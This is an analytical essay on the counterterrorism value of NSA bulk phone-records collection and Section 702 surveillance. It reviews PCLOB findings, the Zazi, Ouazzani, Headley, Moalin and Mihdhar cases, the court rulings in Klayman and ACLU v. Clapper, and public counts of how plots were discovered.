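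The comparison with insurance is even weaker, because an insurer has to pay when a house burns down, but nothing guaranteed that the phone program would produce a useful lead before an attack. Its coverage was also in doubt. Brand told the Senate Judiciary Committee that if the NSA could never collect more than 30 percent of call records, the program would be worth less than if it collected them all.

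Disagreement about privacy explains more of the board's split than any disagreement about the twelve cases. The majority conceded that if the program had only minor effects on privacy, the government's case might justify keeping it on the chance that it would prove critical later. But it considered the harm very serious. It argued that daily collection of nearly every American's call records would discourage people from contacting journalists, lawyers and political groups, and give the state too much power over its citizens. Brand and Cook thought the harm was small, so they were willing to accept it for a benefit that nobody had yet seen.

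### The September 11 example

Defenders of the program had one specific example of what it might do. In early 2000 the NSA was listening to calls at an al-Qaeda safe house in Yemen, some of them from a man called Khalid. This was Khalid al-Mihdhar, one of the future hijackers, calling from San Diego. The NSA did not have the number he was calling from, so it did not know he was in the United States. Officials had used this case in FISA court applications, litigation and testimony to Congress, and Brand cited it in her dissent.

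The Board gave two reasons for rejecting it. First, the government already had enough information to find Mihdhar but failed to share it. The CIA knew that he had a US visa and did not tell the FBI or put him on a watchlist, and in San Diego he was living with a long-time FBI informant. Second, the NSA knew the safe house's number, so the government could have asked US phone companies for records of calls to or from it. This could have identified the San Diego number without collecting anyone else's records.

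The second reason matters more for deciding whether to keep bulk collection. Even if the San Diego number would have led to the hijackers, the example shows the value of searching phone records for a known suspect number, which the government could do without the program. Clarke, a senior counterterrorism official at the time, told the Senate Judiciary Committee that nobody could say accurately how changing one fact would have changed the outcome. He added that the government had held the relevant information for more than two years, and that if the agencies had shared it, the FBI could have got a warrant in good time.

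### What the members agreed on

Despite the split, Medine told Congress that ten of the Board's twelve recommendations were unanimous. One called for immediate limits on the program. All five members, including the program's supporters, wanted the NSA to keep records for three years instead of five and to stop its searches at the second hop instead of the third. By the Board's calculation, the third hop accounted for most of the numbers that a search brought in. The NSA's general counsel had told the Board that three years of records probably held most of the value, and Brand believed that neither change would sacrifice operational value.

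Within weeks the FISA court, at the attorney general's request, limited searches to two hops and required a judge to approve each seed before the NSA could use it. Obama also announced that phone companies would hold the records, much as the Review Group had proposed. Bulk collection continued in the meantime. According to Common Dreams (2015), the Board reviewed progress in January 2015 and listed its recommendation to end the program as "Not implemented", with legislation proposed.

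## Five cases followed from first lead to outcome

Officials had publicly described four of the twelve phone-records cases, and they often added a fifth example, the September 11 attacks, which happened before the program began. Court papers, testimony and the Board's report give the order of events in each case. The order matters because even accurate information can't have uncovered a plot if the FBI received it after identifying the suspects.

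### Najibullah Zazi and the New York subway

In September 2009 the NSA was using Section 702 to monitor an al-Qaeda courier in Pakistan. On September 6 and 7 it intercepted emails to him from an unidentified person in the United States. According to PCLOB, the writer wanted the correct mixture of ingredients for certain explosives, and his urgent tone suggested that an attack was imminent. The FBI used a national security letter to identify him as Najibullah Zazi, who lived near Denver, and on September 7 it began watching his home around the clock.

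The next day Zazi rented a car and searched online for home improvement stores in Queens, where he could buy an acid used in explosives. He set off for New York on September 9 with agents following him and arrived on September 10. By then more than 100 agents from the FBI's Denver office were working on the case. Zazi later said he had planned to meet his associates in New York, finish the bombs and set them off on subway lines in Manhattan.

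The authorities ended the plot by accidentally alerting Zazi to their investigation. Police stopped his car on the George Washington Bridge, told him it was a random drug search and let him go. At about the same time, investigators showed photographs of him to an imam, Ahmad Wais Afzali, who told Zazi by phone what they had asked. Zazi flew home on September 12. He later said that he and his associates had dropped their plans because they knew the government was watching. Agents found bomb components in Queens on September 14 and arrested Zazi on September 19.

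Surveillance still deserves some credit. Afzali could warn Zazi only because the intercepted emails had led investigators to ask about him. Section 702 passes the but-for test unless some other source would have led the FBI to Zazi within those few days, and no public account mentions one. The bombs might not have worked, since Zazi was still asking for the recipe a few days before he set out.

Phone records contributed much less. The NSA gave the FBI a report on calls from Zazi's phone early in the investigation and more leads later, but none of these identified his New York associates or the apartments where agents found the components. The one concrete result was the phone number that Joyce had described to Leahy, which belonged to Adis Medunjanin, one of the New York plotters, whom the FBI had already connected to Zazi. Medunjanin had been under suspicion since September, but agents did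 not arrest him until January 2010, so the NSA's ability to search its records quickly can hardly have mattered. The Board also saw no sign that the FBI needed bulk collection to get the number.

It is less clear whether the government could have read the emails without Section 702. Associated Press reporters who examined the case, cited by ProPublica, pointed out that the FBI had regularly monitored email accounts linked to terrorists before Congress passed the surveillance laws of 2007 and 2008. The courier was a known al-Qaeda figure, so the government could probably have obtained an ordinary court order, but it would have needed that order before September 6. The case therefore shows the value of reading the courier's email more clearly than the value of doing so without an individual warrant.

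The NSA may also have needed help to find the account. In *FISA Reauthorization Fearmongering and Disinformation Kicks Into Overdrive*, a post for the libertarian Cato Institute, Eddington (2026) wrote that British intelligence had allegedly supplied the courier's address. If so, the British shared the credit, although the address was of little use until someone collected the messages. Eddington is a critic of Section 702, but he accepted this as the one well-documented case in which Section 702 had helped to prevent an attack on American soil. He wrongly stated that the FBI disrupted the plot before Zazi reached New York. By the Board's chronology, Zazi spent about two days in the city.

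### Khalid Ouazzani and the New York Stock Exchange

The Stock Exchange case also began with a foreigner the NSA was already watching. According to *ACLU v. Clapper* (Pauley, 2013), the agency discovered in January 2009 that an extremist it was monitoring in Yemen was in contact with someone in Kansas City, Missouri. The FBI identified this person as Khalid Ouazzani and found that he was in touch with others in the United States who were thinking about bombing the New York Stock Exchange. The NSA was probably using Section 702, since by Alexander's count that authority had played a role in 53 of the 54 cases.

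The NSA searched its phone records only after the FBI had found the plot and identified the people involved. The NSA gave the FBI additional numbers as leads, but the FBI had already learned of the same connections by other means.

There is also some doubt about whether this was a plot at all. PCLOB said the men were in the "very initial stages" of devising a plan. The details ProPublica collected make it look even less serious. *The Kansas City Star* had reported that one of the men put together a short report using the kind of information anyone could get from Google Earth, tourist maps and brochures. His contact in Yemen tore it up and threw it away without showing it to anyone else. Ouazzani also sent more than $20,000 to men in Yemen who, judging from court records, may have been swindling him.

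The Board wrote that all the men were eventually convicted "for their roles in the nascent plot", but ProPublica found that prosecutors had charged nobody with planning this attack or any other. Ouazzani pleaded guilty in 2010 to bank fraud, money laundering and conspiring to provide material support to al-Qaeda, and in 2013 a judge sentenced him to 14 years in prison. ProPublica's description is more precise because it rests on the actual charges. The surveillance of the man in Yemen deserves credit for exposing Ouazzani, and the convictions are good evidence that he was helping al-Qaeda, but they are poor evidence that anyone would have bombed the exchange. The idea may well have been abandoned when the report was torn up, in which case the FBI had no attack left to prevent.

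### David Headley and the Danish newspaper

David Headley, a Chicago resident and former informant for the Drug Enforcement Administration, scouted the offices of a Danish newspaper that had published cartoons of the Prophet Mohammed for a planned attack. His arrest in October 2009 ended his part in the plot. Prosecutors later also charged him with helping the Pakistan-based militant group Lashkar-e-Taiba prepare its 2008 attack on Mumbai. He pleaded guilty and cooperated.

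Accounts of the first lead conflict. Pauley, who relied on the government's evidence, wrote that the NSA discovered Headley's plans while monitoring a terrorist affiliated with al-Qaeda. ProPublica did its own investigation and concluded that a tip from British intelligence had led the authorities to him. Both could be partly right if the NSA intercepted something about Headley after the British had reported him, but then its surveillance would have added to the investigation without starting it. The Board did not settle which account was correct in its phone-records report. It established only that law enforcement had identified Headley, and learned about his associates overseas, without using the phone program.

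The NSA searched the phone records during the investigation and sent numbers to the FBI. The numbers corroborated call data that the FBI had obtained independently. One of the two judges discussed below concluded from the FBI's description that they may not have arrived before the arrest.

The phone program had been running for about two years when Headley helped prepare the Mumbai attack. It did not identify him, although an American resident working with a foreign terrorist group was the kind of person it was meant to find. The published accounts do not show whom he was calling at the time, so the records may never have contained a suspicious link. Still, a list of successes could include the Danish plot and leave out Mumbai.

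### Basaaly Moalin and al-Shabaab

In the Moalin case, unlike the other three, the first lead came from phone records. In 2007 the NSA was tracking a number in Somalia associated with al-Shabaab, and the records showed an indirect connection between that number and one in San Diego. When the NSA reported this, the FBI realized the San Diego number had already come up in other investigations. The FBI traced it to Basaaly Moalin, a taxi driver who had immigrated from Somalia.

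The FBI had investigated Moalin before, in 2003 according to his lawyer's *Petition for Writ of Certiorari* (Dratel, 2025), and had closed the case for lack of evidence. After the NSA's tip, it reopened the case and obtained an ordinary FISA court order, aimed at Moalin alone, to tap his phone. The wiretap ran from December 2007 until August 2008 and produced most of the evidence at trial.

In *United States v. Moalin*, Judge Berzon (2020) of the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, described the calls. A man known as Shikhalow asked Moalin for money for "rations", and Moalin offered him the use of a house in Somalia with an attic suitable for hiding documents and weapons. Prosecutors said Shikhalow was Aden Hashi Ayrow, an al-Shabaab leader killed by a US missile in May 2008. The defendants said he was a local police commissioner and that their money was for regional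 administrations in a country without a working government.

A jury convicted Moalin and three other men on all counts in February 2013, and Moalin received an 18-year sentence. ProPublica reported that he sent $8,500, but prosecutors set out to prove at trial that the four men together had sent $10,900. Nobody accused them of planning an attack. The last payments in the case date from the summer of 2008, and the government did not bring charges until October 2010, about three years after the tip. The case therefore does not support the argument that investigators needed bulk records for speed.

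PCLOB suggested two other ways the FBI might have found Moalin. Agents could have noticed that his number was a common link among their pending investigations, or the government could have requested phone company records for the Somali number, which it already knew. The second route was less certain to work because the connection was indirect. The first request would probably have produced only the number in between, and someone would then have had to decide whether to pursue it. The Board conceded that conventional methods might have been slower or less likely to work. Moalin's case is thus the best example of what the second hop can do, although nobody has shown that the FBI needed it to find him.

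### "A contrary impression"

Moalin's lawyers learned of the phone program's role only a few months after the trial, when officials began to defend the program in public. Joyce told the House Intelligence Committee in June 2013 that without the NSA's tip the FBI "would not have been able to reopen that investigation". His statement helped the program's supporters in Congress, but it also helped the defense. If the tip had been essential and the collection was illegal, Moalin could argue that the wiretap evidence was a product of illegal surveillance. He asked for a new trial in September 2013, and the trial judge refused.

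On September 2, 2020, the Ninth Circuit ruled that the phone program had broken the law. The statute required the government to show that records were relevant to a particular investigation before collecting them, but the program collected them in bulk. Berzon, writing for the three-judge panel, added that the collection may also have violated the Fourth Amendment, which prohibits unreasonable searches. But the court upheld the convictions. After reading the classified wiretap applications, the judges concluded that the phone records had not tainted the trial evidence and that the government had not needed them to justify the wiretap. Berzon wrote that if officials had given the public a different impression, it was "inconsistent with the contents of the classified record".

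emptywheel's *Basaaly Moalin Wins His Appeal But Gets Nothing* (2020) took this to mean that the bulk records were not very central to getting the warrant. That is a fair reading, but it does not follow that Joyce's claim was false. He had talked about reopening the investigation, whereas the court was deciding whether the trial evidence was legally a product of the phone records. A tip can start an inquiry that then turns up enough other evidence for a wiretap. The Board, which had also seen classified material, called the NSA's report "the catalyst" for the FBI's interest in the number. Both accounts can be true if the tip prompted the FBI to look again and the case for a wiretap rested on what it found or already had.

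Even on this generous reading, the ruling weakens the program's best success story. The judges had much better evidence than the public did, and they said that officials' statements might have misled people. But nobody else can check their reasoning. Dratel objected that the courts had reviewed the surveillance material without letting even defense lawyers with security clearances see it. He also pointed to an FBI email, which prosecutors disclosed two days before the trial, as a sign that there may have been other surveillance. In the email, an agent told the linguist monitoring Moalin's calls that another agency had learned of a failed attempt by Ayrow to phone Moalin. The Ninth Circuit refused to rehear the case in February 2025, and Dratel petitioned the Supreme Court later that year. By then Moalin had served his prison term and moved to a halfway house.

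### Khalid al-Mihdhar before September 11

Mihdhar's calls from San Diego to the al-Qaeda safe house in Yemen predate both programs, so they are a different sort of evidence. The NSA intercepted seven of the calls, but its analysts did not have his phone number and wrongly concluded that he was overseas. Pauley opened his opinion with this story and wrote that phone records would have supplied the missing information.

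For the program to have prevented the attacks, an analyst would first have had to search for the safe house's number and notice the San Diego number among its contacts. The FBI would then have had to identify Mihdhar and either arrest him or follow him closely enough to find the other hijackers. The phone program could have helped only with the first step. The FBI also could not have arrested Mihdhar quickly, because he made the San Diego calls in early 2000, left the country that June and did not return until 2001.

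The Board's first reply to this example was that the agencies had failed to share what they already knew. The same was true in 2001, when Mihdhar was able to return because he was still not on a watchlist. According to the September 11 commission, whose report PCLOB quoted, the CIA, the FBI or both had four apparent opportunities that year to renew the search for him and another future hijacker, Nawaf al-Hazmi. It is hard to be confident that the agencies would have made better use of one more fact in the NSA's files.

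The other reply was that a targeted request for the safe house's call records would have been enough. A defender of bulk collection might object that nobody had a reason to ask, because the NSA thought Mihdhar was abroad. Analysts can routinely search a database for any suspicious foreign number, but they would send requests to several companies only if someone thought it worth the effort. That is a reasonable argument for making searches easy, but the safe house was a prominent al-Qaeda site whose calls the NSA had been intercepting since the late 1990s. If any foreign number justified a standing request to the phone companies, this one did, and such a request would not have involved everyone else's records.

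### Two judges and the same three examples

In December 2013 two federal judges considered the subway, Stock Exchange and Headley cases and reached opposite conclusions about the phone program. On December 16 Leon (2013) found in *Klayman v. Obama*, a lawsuit by the conservative lawyer Larry Klayman, that the program was probably unconstitutional. Eleven days later Pauley dismissed a similar suit by the American Civil Liberties Union. Robert Holley, a senior FBI counterterrorism official, gave written evidence in both suits and used these three cases to illustrate the program's value. He did not cite Moalin's case, the only one in which the first lead came from phone records.

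Leon examined Holley's account of the phone records. In the Stock Exchange case, the FBI had investigated the plot before turning to the records "to ensure that all potential connections were identified", and Holley did not say that they had revealed anything new. In the Headley case, the FBI appeared to Leon to have used them only after the arrest. In the subway case, they had produced a new number for Medunjanin, but nothing suggested that it was immediately useful. Leon concluded that the government had not cited "a single instance" in which analysis of the records had stopped an imminent attack or helped with anything else urgent.

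In Pauley's summaries, the NSA intercepts a suspect's communications, the FBI investigates, and the phone records appear at or near the end. The summaries are mostly accurate, but they are much better evidence for intercepting foreign suspects' messages than for collecting Americans' phone records. Pauley nevertheless treated them as "ample justification" for the phone program. He also quoted Joyce's statement that "every tool is essential and vital", which did not distinguish one tool from another.

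The judges' legal reasoning explains some of this difference. Leon thought collecting the records was a search, and that he had to weigh the intrusion on privacy against how well the program worked. He concentrated on speed because the government's witnesses had emphasized it. Pauley thought *Smith v. Maryland* settled the matter, because the Supreme Court held in that 1979 case that people cannot expect privacy in the numbers they dial. He therefore did not need to weigh the program's results when deciding whether it was constitutional, and discussed them only when considering whether an injunction would be in the public interest.

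Pauley also declined to ask whether the government could have got the same information less intrusively. The Supreme Court does not require the least intrusive search, and he quoted its warning that judges looking back at a case "can almost always imagine some alternative means". That caution is sensible when a judge is deciding whether a search was legal. But the case for bulk collection depends on how it compares with requesting the records of particular suspects, which investigators could always do, and Pauley did not make that comparison.

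Leon read the three examples more carefully, and the Board, which had access to the files, reached much the same view five weeks later. But Leon's test was narrow, since a program could be useful in long investigations without ever stopping an imminent attack, and he was working from a limited record. He noted that the government could have asked to show him classified evidence in private and had chosen not to. That choice suggests it had no success to show, but officials might have kept a real one secret for other reasons. The Board's review of all twelve cases makes that unlikely.

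Appeals courts ruled in both cases in 2015 on grounds other than whether the program worked. One sent Leon's case back to him over the plaintiffs' right to sue. They were customers of Verizon Wireless, but the government had acknowledged bulk collection only from Verizon Business, another part of the company, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Klayman v. Obama*. The other court rejected Pauley's ruling because it did not think Section 215 authorized the program.

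### How far the cases can be trusted

Case histories can show details that a total of 54 leaves out, such as who knew what and when. They can establish that the emails to Pakistan came first in the Zazi investigation, or that the FBI already had the phone numbers the NSA sent it about Ouazzani.

These five cases cannot show how often a program works. Officials chose which four to make public, and presumably did not choose the weakest, so finding two serious plots among them does not mean that about 27 of the 54 were serious. The cases also do not show how many of the NSA's leads wasted the FBI's time, or how many plotters both programs missed. The Mihdhar case has the opposite bias, since people picked it out after the attacks, when they already knew which phone number had mattered.

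| Case | Was there a plot? | Was it stopped? | Would it have been stopped without the program? | Who checked? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zazi | Yes, and close to being carried out | Yes, when Zazi learned that the FBI was watching him | Without phone records, yes; without Section 702, perhaps not | The Board |
| Ouazzani | At most a very early one | It may have collapsed by itself | Without phone records, nothing would have changed; without the surveillance in Yemen, the FBI might have missed Ouazzani's support for al-Qaeda | The Board and ProPublica |
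| Headley | Yes | Yes, by his arrest | Without phone records, yes; without other NSA surveillance, probably, if the British tip came first | The Board and ProPublica |
| Moalin | No, he sent money to al-Shabaab | There was no attack to stop, but a jury convicted him | The FBI might have found him without phone records | The Board and the Ninth Circuit |
| Mihdhar | Yes, the September 11 attacks | No | Neither program existed, but a targeted request could have identified his number | The September 11 commission and the Board |

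## Counts made from court records and news reports

Researchers who cannot see classified files have counted terrorism cases using indictments, trial records and news reports. Unlike the official list of 54, such a count can include every known case, whoever solved it, and show how the authorities first heard of it. But the public record may leave out a secret lead.

### The 225 people in the New America study

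The best-known of these counts, *Do NSA's Bulk Surveillance Programs Stop Terrorists?* (Bergen, Sterman and colleagues, 2014), came out on January 13, 2014, ten days before the Board's report on phone records. Written for the New America Foundation, a think tank, it covers 225 American citizens or residents whom al-Qaeda or a like-minded group had recruited or inspired, and who had been indicted, convicted or killed since September 11. It leaves out supporters of groups that do not target the United States, such as Hamas and Hezbollah. It also leaves out people acquitted in court and people facing only lesser charges, such as immigration violations, with no demonstrable tie to terrorism.

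For each person, they read court records and news stories and recorded which method had played the "initiating or key role" in the investigation.

| How the investigation began | People | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Unclear | 62 | 27.6% |
| Tip from family or community | 40 | 17.8% |
| Informant | 36 | 16.0% |
| Report of suspicious activity from someone else | 19 | 8.4% |
| Intelligence from the CIA, the FBI or another source outside the NSA | 18 | 8.0% |
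| Routine law enforcement | 12 | 5.3% |
| Only after a violent incident | 12 | 5.3% |
| Section 702 | 10 | 4.4% |
| The suspect publicized his own extremism | 9 | 4.0% |
| Section 215 phone records | 4 | 1.8% |
| NSA surveillance under an unknown authority | 3 | 1.3% |

Conventional methods started the investigations of about 60 percent of the 225, and NSA surveillance of any kind started 7.5 percent. The government also used evidence from ordinary FISA warrants in at least 48 of the cases, though the records do not show at what stage. Bergen and colleagues concluded that officials' claims about the programs were "overblown and even misleading" and that the phone records had "no discernible impact" on preventing acts of terrorism.

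They also concluded that the agencies' main problem was failing to understand and share what they already knew. They based this on a handful of missed warnings, not on the count. In one case, intelligence agencies had intercepted emails to a radical cleric from Nidal Hasan, the army psychiatrist who later killed 13 people at Fort Hood in 2009. Such cases show that collecting a message is not enough to prevent an attack, but a list of failures cannot establish how often plots are missed because of poor sharing rather than missing information.

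The 17 people in the NSA rows came from eight investigations. The four in the phone-records row are Moalin and his three co-defendants, who were all part of one investigation. The ten under Section 702 came from four investigations: the Zazi, Headley and Ouazzani cases, and the case against two Uzbek men accused of giving $300 and other support to a terrorist group. The last three people were in separate cases that anonymous officials had linked to the NSA. Bergen and colleagues thought only one of the eight investigations concerned an operational al-Qaeda plot to attack inside the United States.

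Some of the coding is debatable. The researchers listed Headley and Zazi under Section 702, though they argued in the text that British intelligence had started both investigations. They also credited the NSA with the case of Mohamed Osman Mohamud, who tried to bomb a Christmas tree lighting in Portland, Oregon, in 2010. Mohamud's father had warned the FBI at about the time of the first intercepts, and the researchers acknowledged that his warning may have started the investigation.

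Even if the NSA had secretly started all 62 unclear cases, its share would rise to only 35 percent, and conventional methods would still account for 60 percent. But a case can also be misclassified. If an NSA lead prompts the FBI to send in an informant, the court record may mention only the informant. Informants appeared in 23 of the unclear cases, which Bergen and colleagues took as a sign that any NSA role was limited. The Portland case suggests otherwise, because the informants there seem to have come after the intercepts.

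### "Fatally flawed"

On January 23, Wittes (2014) called the study "fatally flawed" in *A Critique of the New America Foundation's Recent NSA Report*. Wittes edited Lawfare, a website on national security law. He objected mainly that the researchers had looked for a foreign intelligence agency's work in American criminal cases. The ideal NSA operation might disrupt a group overseas and never produce a US indictment. When the agency passes a lead to the FBI, prosecutors usually present the FBI's evidence and keep the lead out of court. He compared this to judging a fire department by criminal trials, where its work would appear only in a few arson cases.

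Wittes was right about plots abroad. Alexander had placed 41 of the 54 official cases in Europe, Asia and Africa, and those could enter the New America dataset only if they involved an American citizen or resident. The study therefore cannot be used to test most of what officials said about Section 702. Just Security, another legal website, still took the 4.4 percent figure as a sign that Section 702 was less valuable than people had assumed. Wittes's objection applies much less to the study's findings on the phone program, which was supposed to find people like the 225 in the dataset.

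Bergen and colleagues had already acknowledged that the government sometimes conceals the source of a case, giving the example of drug enforcement agents trained to hide the role of a unit that analyzed phone metadata. But they thought officials were unlikely to conceal major successes while the programs' survival was in question. Chong (2014) quoted this answer in another Lawfare article, *"Overblown" and "Misleading"?*, but still thought that relying entirely on public information limited the study. The government had argued in court that discussing successes could expose sources and methods, as NHPR pointed out in *Review Of Terrorism Cases Finds NSA Spying Helped Very Little*.

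The official figures give a rough idea of how many cases the study could have missed. By Alexander's count, Section 702 had played a role in all but one of the 54 cases, and so in at least 12 of the 13 with a US nexus. Bergen and colleagues found four investigations that it had started. Section 702 could have played a role in the others without starting them, and some may not have led to charges against anyone in the United States. Still, the government can take a long time to disclose that it used Section 702. In the Uzbek case, it did so only in an October 2013 court filing, though the men's alleged support for the group dated from 2011 and 2012.

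This could have only a limited effect on the result. Wittes counted 105 separate incidents behind the 225 people. If Section 702 had started the investigation in 12 of them, its share would be about 11 percent, nearly three times the study's figure but still a small minority.

Counting incidents also answers his complaint that the dataset counts people, several of whom may belong to one plot. The eight NSA investigations make up 7.6 percent of the 105 incidents, almost exactly their share of the people. He also pointed out that 24 of the incidents happened before 2006, when the phone program moved to Section 215, and that more came before Section 702 existed. But he accepted that this was not devastating, because the NSA was collecting phone records and foreigners' messages before either law covered those programs.

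Finally, Wittes objected to the measure itself, writing that information can be critical at any stage of an investigation. In his example, the Boston Marathon bombing, searching the phone records for the Tsarnaev brothers' numbers could have shown whether they had foreign contacts or accomplices still at large, even after the FBI had identified them. A study of first leads does miss this kind of help. But first leads are a sensible way to check officials' public claim that the programs stopped plots, because an investigation that began without the NSA might well have succeeded without it.

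The finding on phone records holds despite these objections, because the Board could see the hidden leads and found no phone-records case stronger than Moalin's. The finding that most terrorism investigations of Americans start with conventional methods probably holds too. The low figure for Section 702 is a poor measure of the program's value, because most of the program's work concerned people whom the study did not cover.

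### Other counts of how plots came to light

Three other studies used similar records to examine how the authorities had discovered or stopped plots. Only the first recorded the initial clue, so their percentages are not strictly comparable.

| Study | Plots | People and police work | Intelligence and surveillance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strom and colleagues | 68 foiled plots of any ideology, 1999–2009 | Law enforcement 51%, public 29% | Intelligence 19% |
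| Dahl, domestic | 89 plots that the authorities stopped, 1987–2010 | Informants, undercover agents and public tips 74% | Signals intelligence 12%, overseas intelligence 8% |
| Dahl, overseas | 39 plots that the authorities stopped, 1987–2010 | Informants, undercover agents and public tips 36% | Signals intelligence 15%, overseas intelligence 56% |
| Crenshaw and colleagues | Foiled jihadist plots against the United States, 1993–2017 | Informants 29%, community and family tips 17% | Surveillance of all kinds 36% |

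In *Building on Clues*, Strom, Hollywood and colleagues (2011) wanted to help local police make better use of reports of suspicious activity. They collected 86 plots against US targets, 18 of which the plotters had carried out, and looked for the clue that first brought each of the other 68 to the authorities' attention. In 12 cases it was a tip from the public, and in another 12 a would-be terrorist had asked an informant or undercover agent for help. Linking a suspect to other investigations or intelligence records ("connecting the dots") triggered a full investigation in only three cases.

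"Building on Clues" cautions that plots foiled by secret intelligence were probably underreported and that its counts should not be mistaken for statistical analysis. The counts also include many plots by American white supremacists and militias, whom the NSA programs were not designed to find. Only 40 of the 86 plots had any link to al-Qaeda or its allies.

The records allow very different readings. Strom and colleagues found some of their cases on a list kept by the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank. But Heritage's own count, *39 Terror Plots Foiled Since 9/11* (Carafano, Zuckerman and McNeill, 2011), overwhelmingly credits the intelligence gathering and information sharing introduced under President Bush.

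*The Plots that Failed* (Dahl, 2011) covers 176 unsuccessful plots against American targets, including some abroad. The authorities stopped 128, the plotters botched 15 and called off nine, and the cause of the other 24 failures was unknown or disputed. Dahl counted every method that had helped to stop a plot, so his categories overlap. In the United States, ordinary human sources helped far more often than any other method. Overseas, the largest category was "overseas intelligence", which covered American operations abroad and help from allies. An ally's tip may have come from an intercepted message, so the 15 percent figure for signals intelligence could be too low.

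One of Dahl's intercept cases was a 2007 plot against Ramstein Air Base in Germany, apparently the Sauerland Group plot that Merkel mentioned in 2013. A study of Americans facing charges would miss a success like this. But Dahl included only plots that failed, and he acknowledged that informants may also have been watching groups whose attacks succeeded. His figures therefore show how often a method appears among failed plots, but not how often it works.

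Dahl later co-wrote *Jihadist Terrorist Plots in the United States* (Crenshaw, Dahl and Wilson 2017), which studied 121 plots, including successful ones, and assigned each foiled plot one primary cause of failure. Surveillance was the most common cause. Part of the change from 2011 comes from the sample, which leaves out the right-wing plots in Dahl's earlier data, and part may reflect the steep rise in jihadist plots after 2010. Informants and tips together still account for about 46 percent, more than surveillance. The surveillance figure also does not separate the NSA from the FBI, so it does not measure the effectiveness of either NSA program. Crenshaw and colleagues called for more research into specific forms of surveillance.

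### The New York police and their fourteen plots

All these studies credit informants with many foiled plots, but an informant can help to create the plot he reports. Dahl's examples of successful human intelligence include the case of four men from Newburgh, New York, who planned to attack synagogues in the Bronx in 2009. He wrote that the authorities apparently discovered the men when they tried to recruit an informant. But ProPublica reported that the informant, posing as a Pakistani terrorist, had spent nearly a year recruiting one of the men, James Cromitie, and had offered him $250,000, a luxury car and a barbershop. The government supplied the fake bombs. A jury rejected the men's entrapment defense, but a judge who refused one of their appeals called the government's conduct "decidedly troubling".

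The Newburgh case was on a list of 14 plots that the New York Police Department (NYPD) published as evidence of its record since September 11. "We have stopped 14 attacks since 9/11," Mayor Michael Bloomberg said in March 2012. That July, a year before he began examining the NSA's 54 cases, Justin Elliott of ProPublica reviewed each case on the NYPD's list. He found two clear-cut plots, perhaps three. Government informants had played a large or dominant part in three more. Law enforcement officials had doubted the credibility or seriousness of another four, and in the last four, someone had considered an attack but dropped the idea or never got beyond talking.

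The NYPD had not uncovered any of the three strongest plots. One was Zazi's, which was discovered through an intercepted email. Another was a plan to blow up airliners flying from London, which the British authorities broke up in 2006. It made the list because one suspect had a memory stick with details of flights to several cities, including New York. The third was the car bomb in Times Square, which Faisal Shahzad planted without the police knowing about him. The department played a larger role in weaker cases, such as a plan to bomb the Herald Square subway station. In that case, its informant, who was paid about $100,000 over three years, told the suspect that a made-up group had approved the plot.

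The department did not answer ProPublica's questions before publication. Its spokesman, Paul Browne, later replied in a comment under the article, which Mother Jones (2012) reproduced. He denied that the department had ever said it stopped 14 plots, and said it had claimed only that New York was the target. The list, as quoted by the civil liberties blog Privacy SOS, did refer to "14 terrorist plots targeting" the city. But its web address, which emptywheel linked to, contained the words "nypd foils plots", and the mayor had said "stopped". A year later, accounts of the NSA's cases similarly changed "contributed to" to "thwarted".

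Bloomberg, by contrast, told reporters that the true number could be double or triple 14, because some terrorists might look at a force with 1,000 officers working on intelligence and counterterrorism and decide not to try. "We'll never know," he said, according to ProPublica. Deterrence is a reasonable argument, and one case on the list offers it some support. Iyman Faris, an al-Qaeda recruit who looked into cutting the cables of the Brooklyn Bridge, decided that the bridge's security and structure made success very unlikely. But if nobody can know how many attacks the police prevented, Bloomberg could not have known that the number was 14.

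Elliott's count also has weaknesses. He relied partly on anonymous federal officials, some from agencies that had declined to take on the cases and so had a reason to belittle them. A commentator for Police1, a police trade website, noted that Elliott had written only that the department "does not appear" to have played a major role in most of the cases. That caution was appropriate because published accounts can omit police work, just as they omit intercepts. Despite the recount, Browne raised the department's number of plots to 16 in December, according to NYPD Confidential's *Everybody Loves Raymond*, a column critical of the police.

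### What the counts have in common

The four studies agree that the authorities usually learned of plots inside the United States from people or from ordinary police work. In the studies that counted intercepted messages separately, they were behind only a minority of cases. This agreement is weaker evidence than four independent results would be, because all the studies used published records, many of them about the same plots. A lead that the government kept secret would be missing from every dataset. The informant figures are probably also too high, to the extent that they include plots that would not have progressed without the informant.

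Official lists err in the other direction, overstating the programs' success, because agencies choose the cases and decide what counts as a plot. The Board's review was less prone to either error. It agreed with the public counts on phone records but not on Section 702, where secret leads and plots abroad matter most.

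## What program records and shutdowns show

The FBI was trying to measure the value of the NSA's leads as early as 2004, nine years before officials cited 54 cases. The public learned the results only in April 2015, when the government released a censored copy of a classified report after *The New York Times* sued for it. The results cover the years before the FISA court supervised the phone program.

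The bulk collection of phone records began under the President's Surveillance Program, code-named Stellar Wind. The program also covered email metadata and let the NSA intercept some international calls and emails without a court order. Congress ordered a review in 2008. The inspectors general, or internal watchdogs, of the Justice Department, the Defense Department, the CIA, the NSA and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence interviewed about 200 people and read thousands of documents (Inspectors General of the DoJ, DoD, CIA, NSA and ODNI, 2009). The findings on the FBI come from the Justice Department Office of the Inspector General's *Report on the President's Surveillance Program* (2009), which the government released again in January 2016 with fewer redactions.

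### Two studies of the NSA's tips

The NSA sent the FBI phone numbers and email addresses that seemed to have some connection to terrorism. FBI headquarters called these "tippers" and passed many to its field offices without revealing which program had produced them.

In December 2005 the *Times* exposed part of Stellar Wind, and the FBI needed figures for Congress. In January 2006 about 30 analysts spent a week tracing the outcomes of a random sample of the tips received from October 2001 through December 2005. They called a tip significant if it led the FBI to identify a terrorist, deport a suspected terrorist or recruit an informant who could report on terrorists. A tip that only led the FBI to open an investigation did not count. By this standard, 1.2 percent of the sampled tips were significant.

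The second study, which followed a question from the FISA court, applied the same definition to every email address the NSA supplied from August 2004 through January 2006. None met it, although some of the tips were recent and many of the related investigations were still open.

The analysts started with a broader definition and narrowed it because they had so little time. But none of the three results in the narrower definition required a plot, and a tip could count even if the FBI already had the information. In one case, the field office was already investigating the person and knew what the tip contained, but its file described the tip as "very beneficial" for connecting him to terrorism. The 1.2 percent therefore measures all contributions, and the rate of unique contributions must have been lower.

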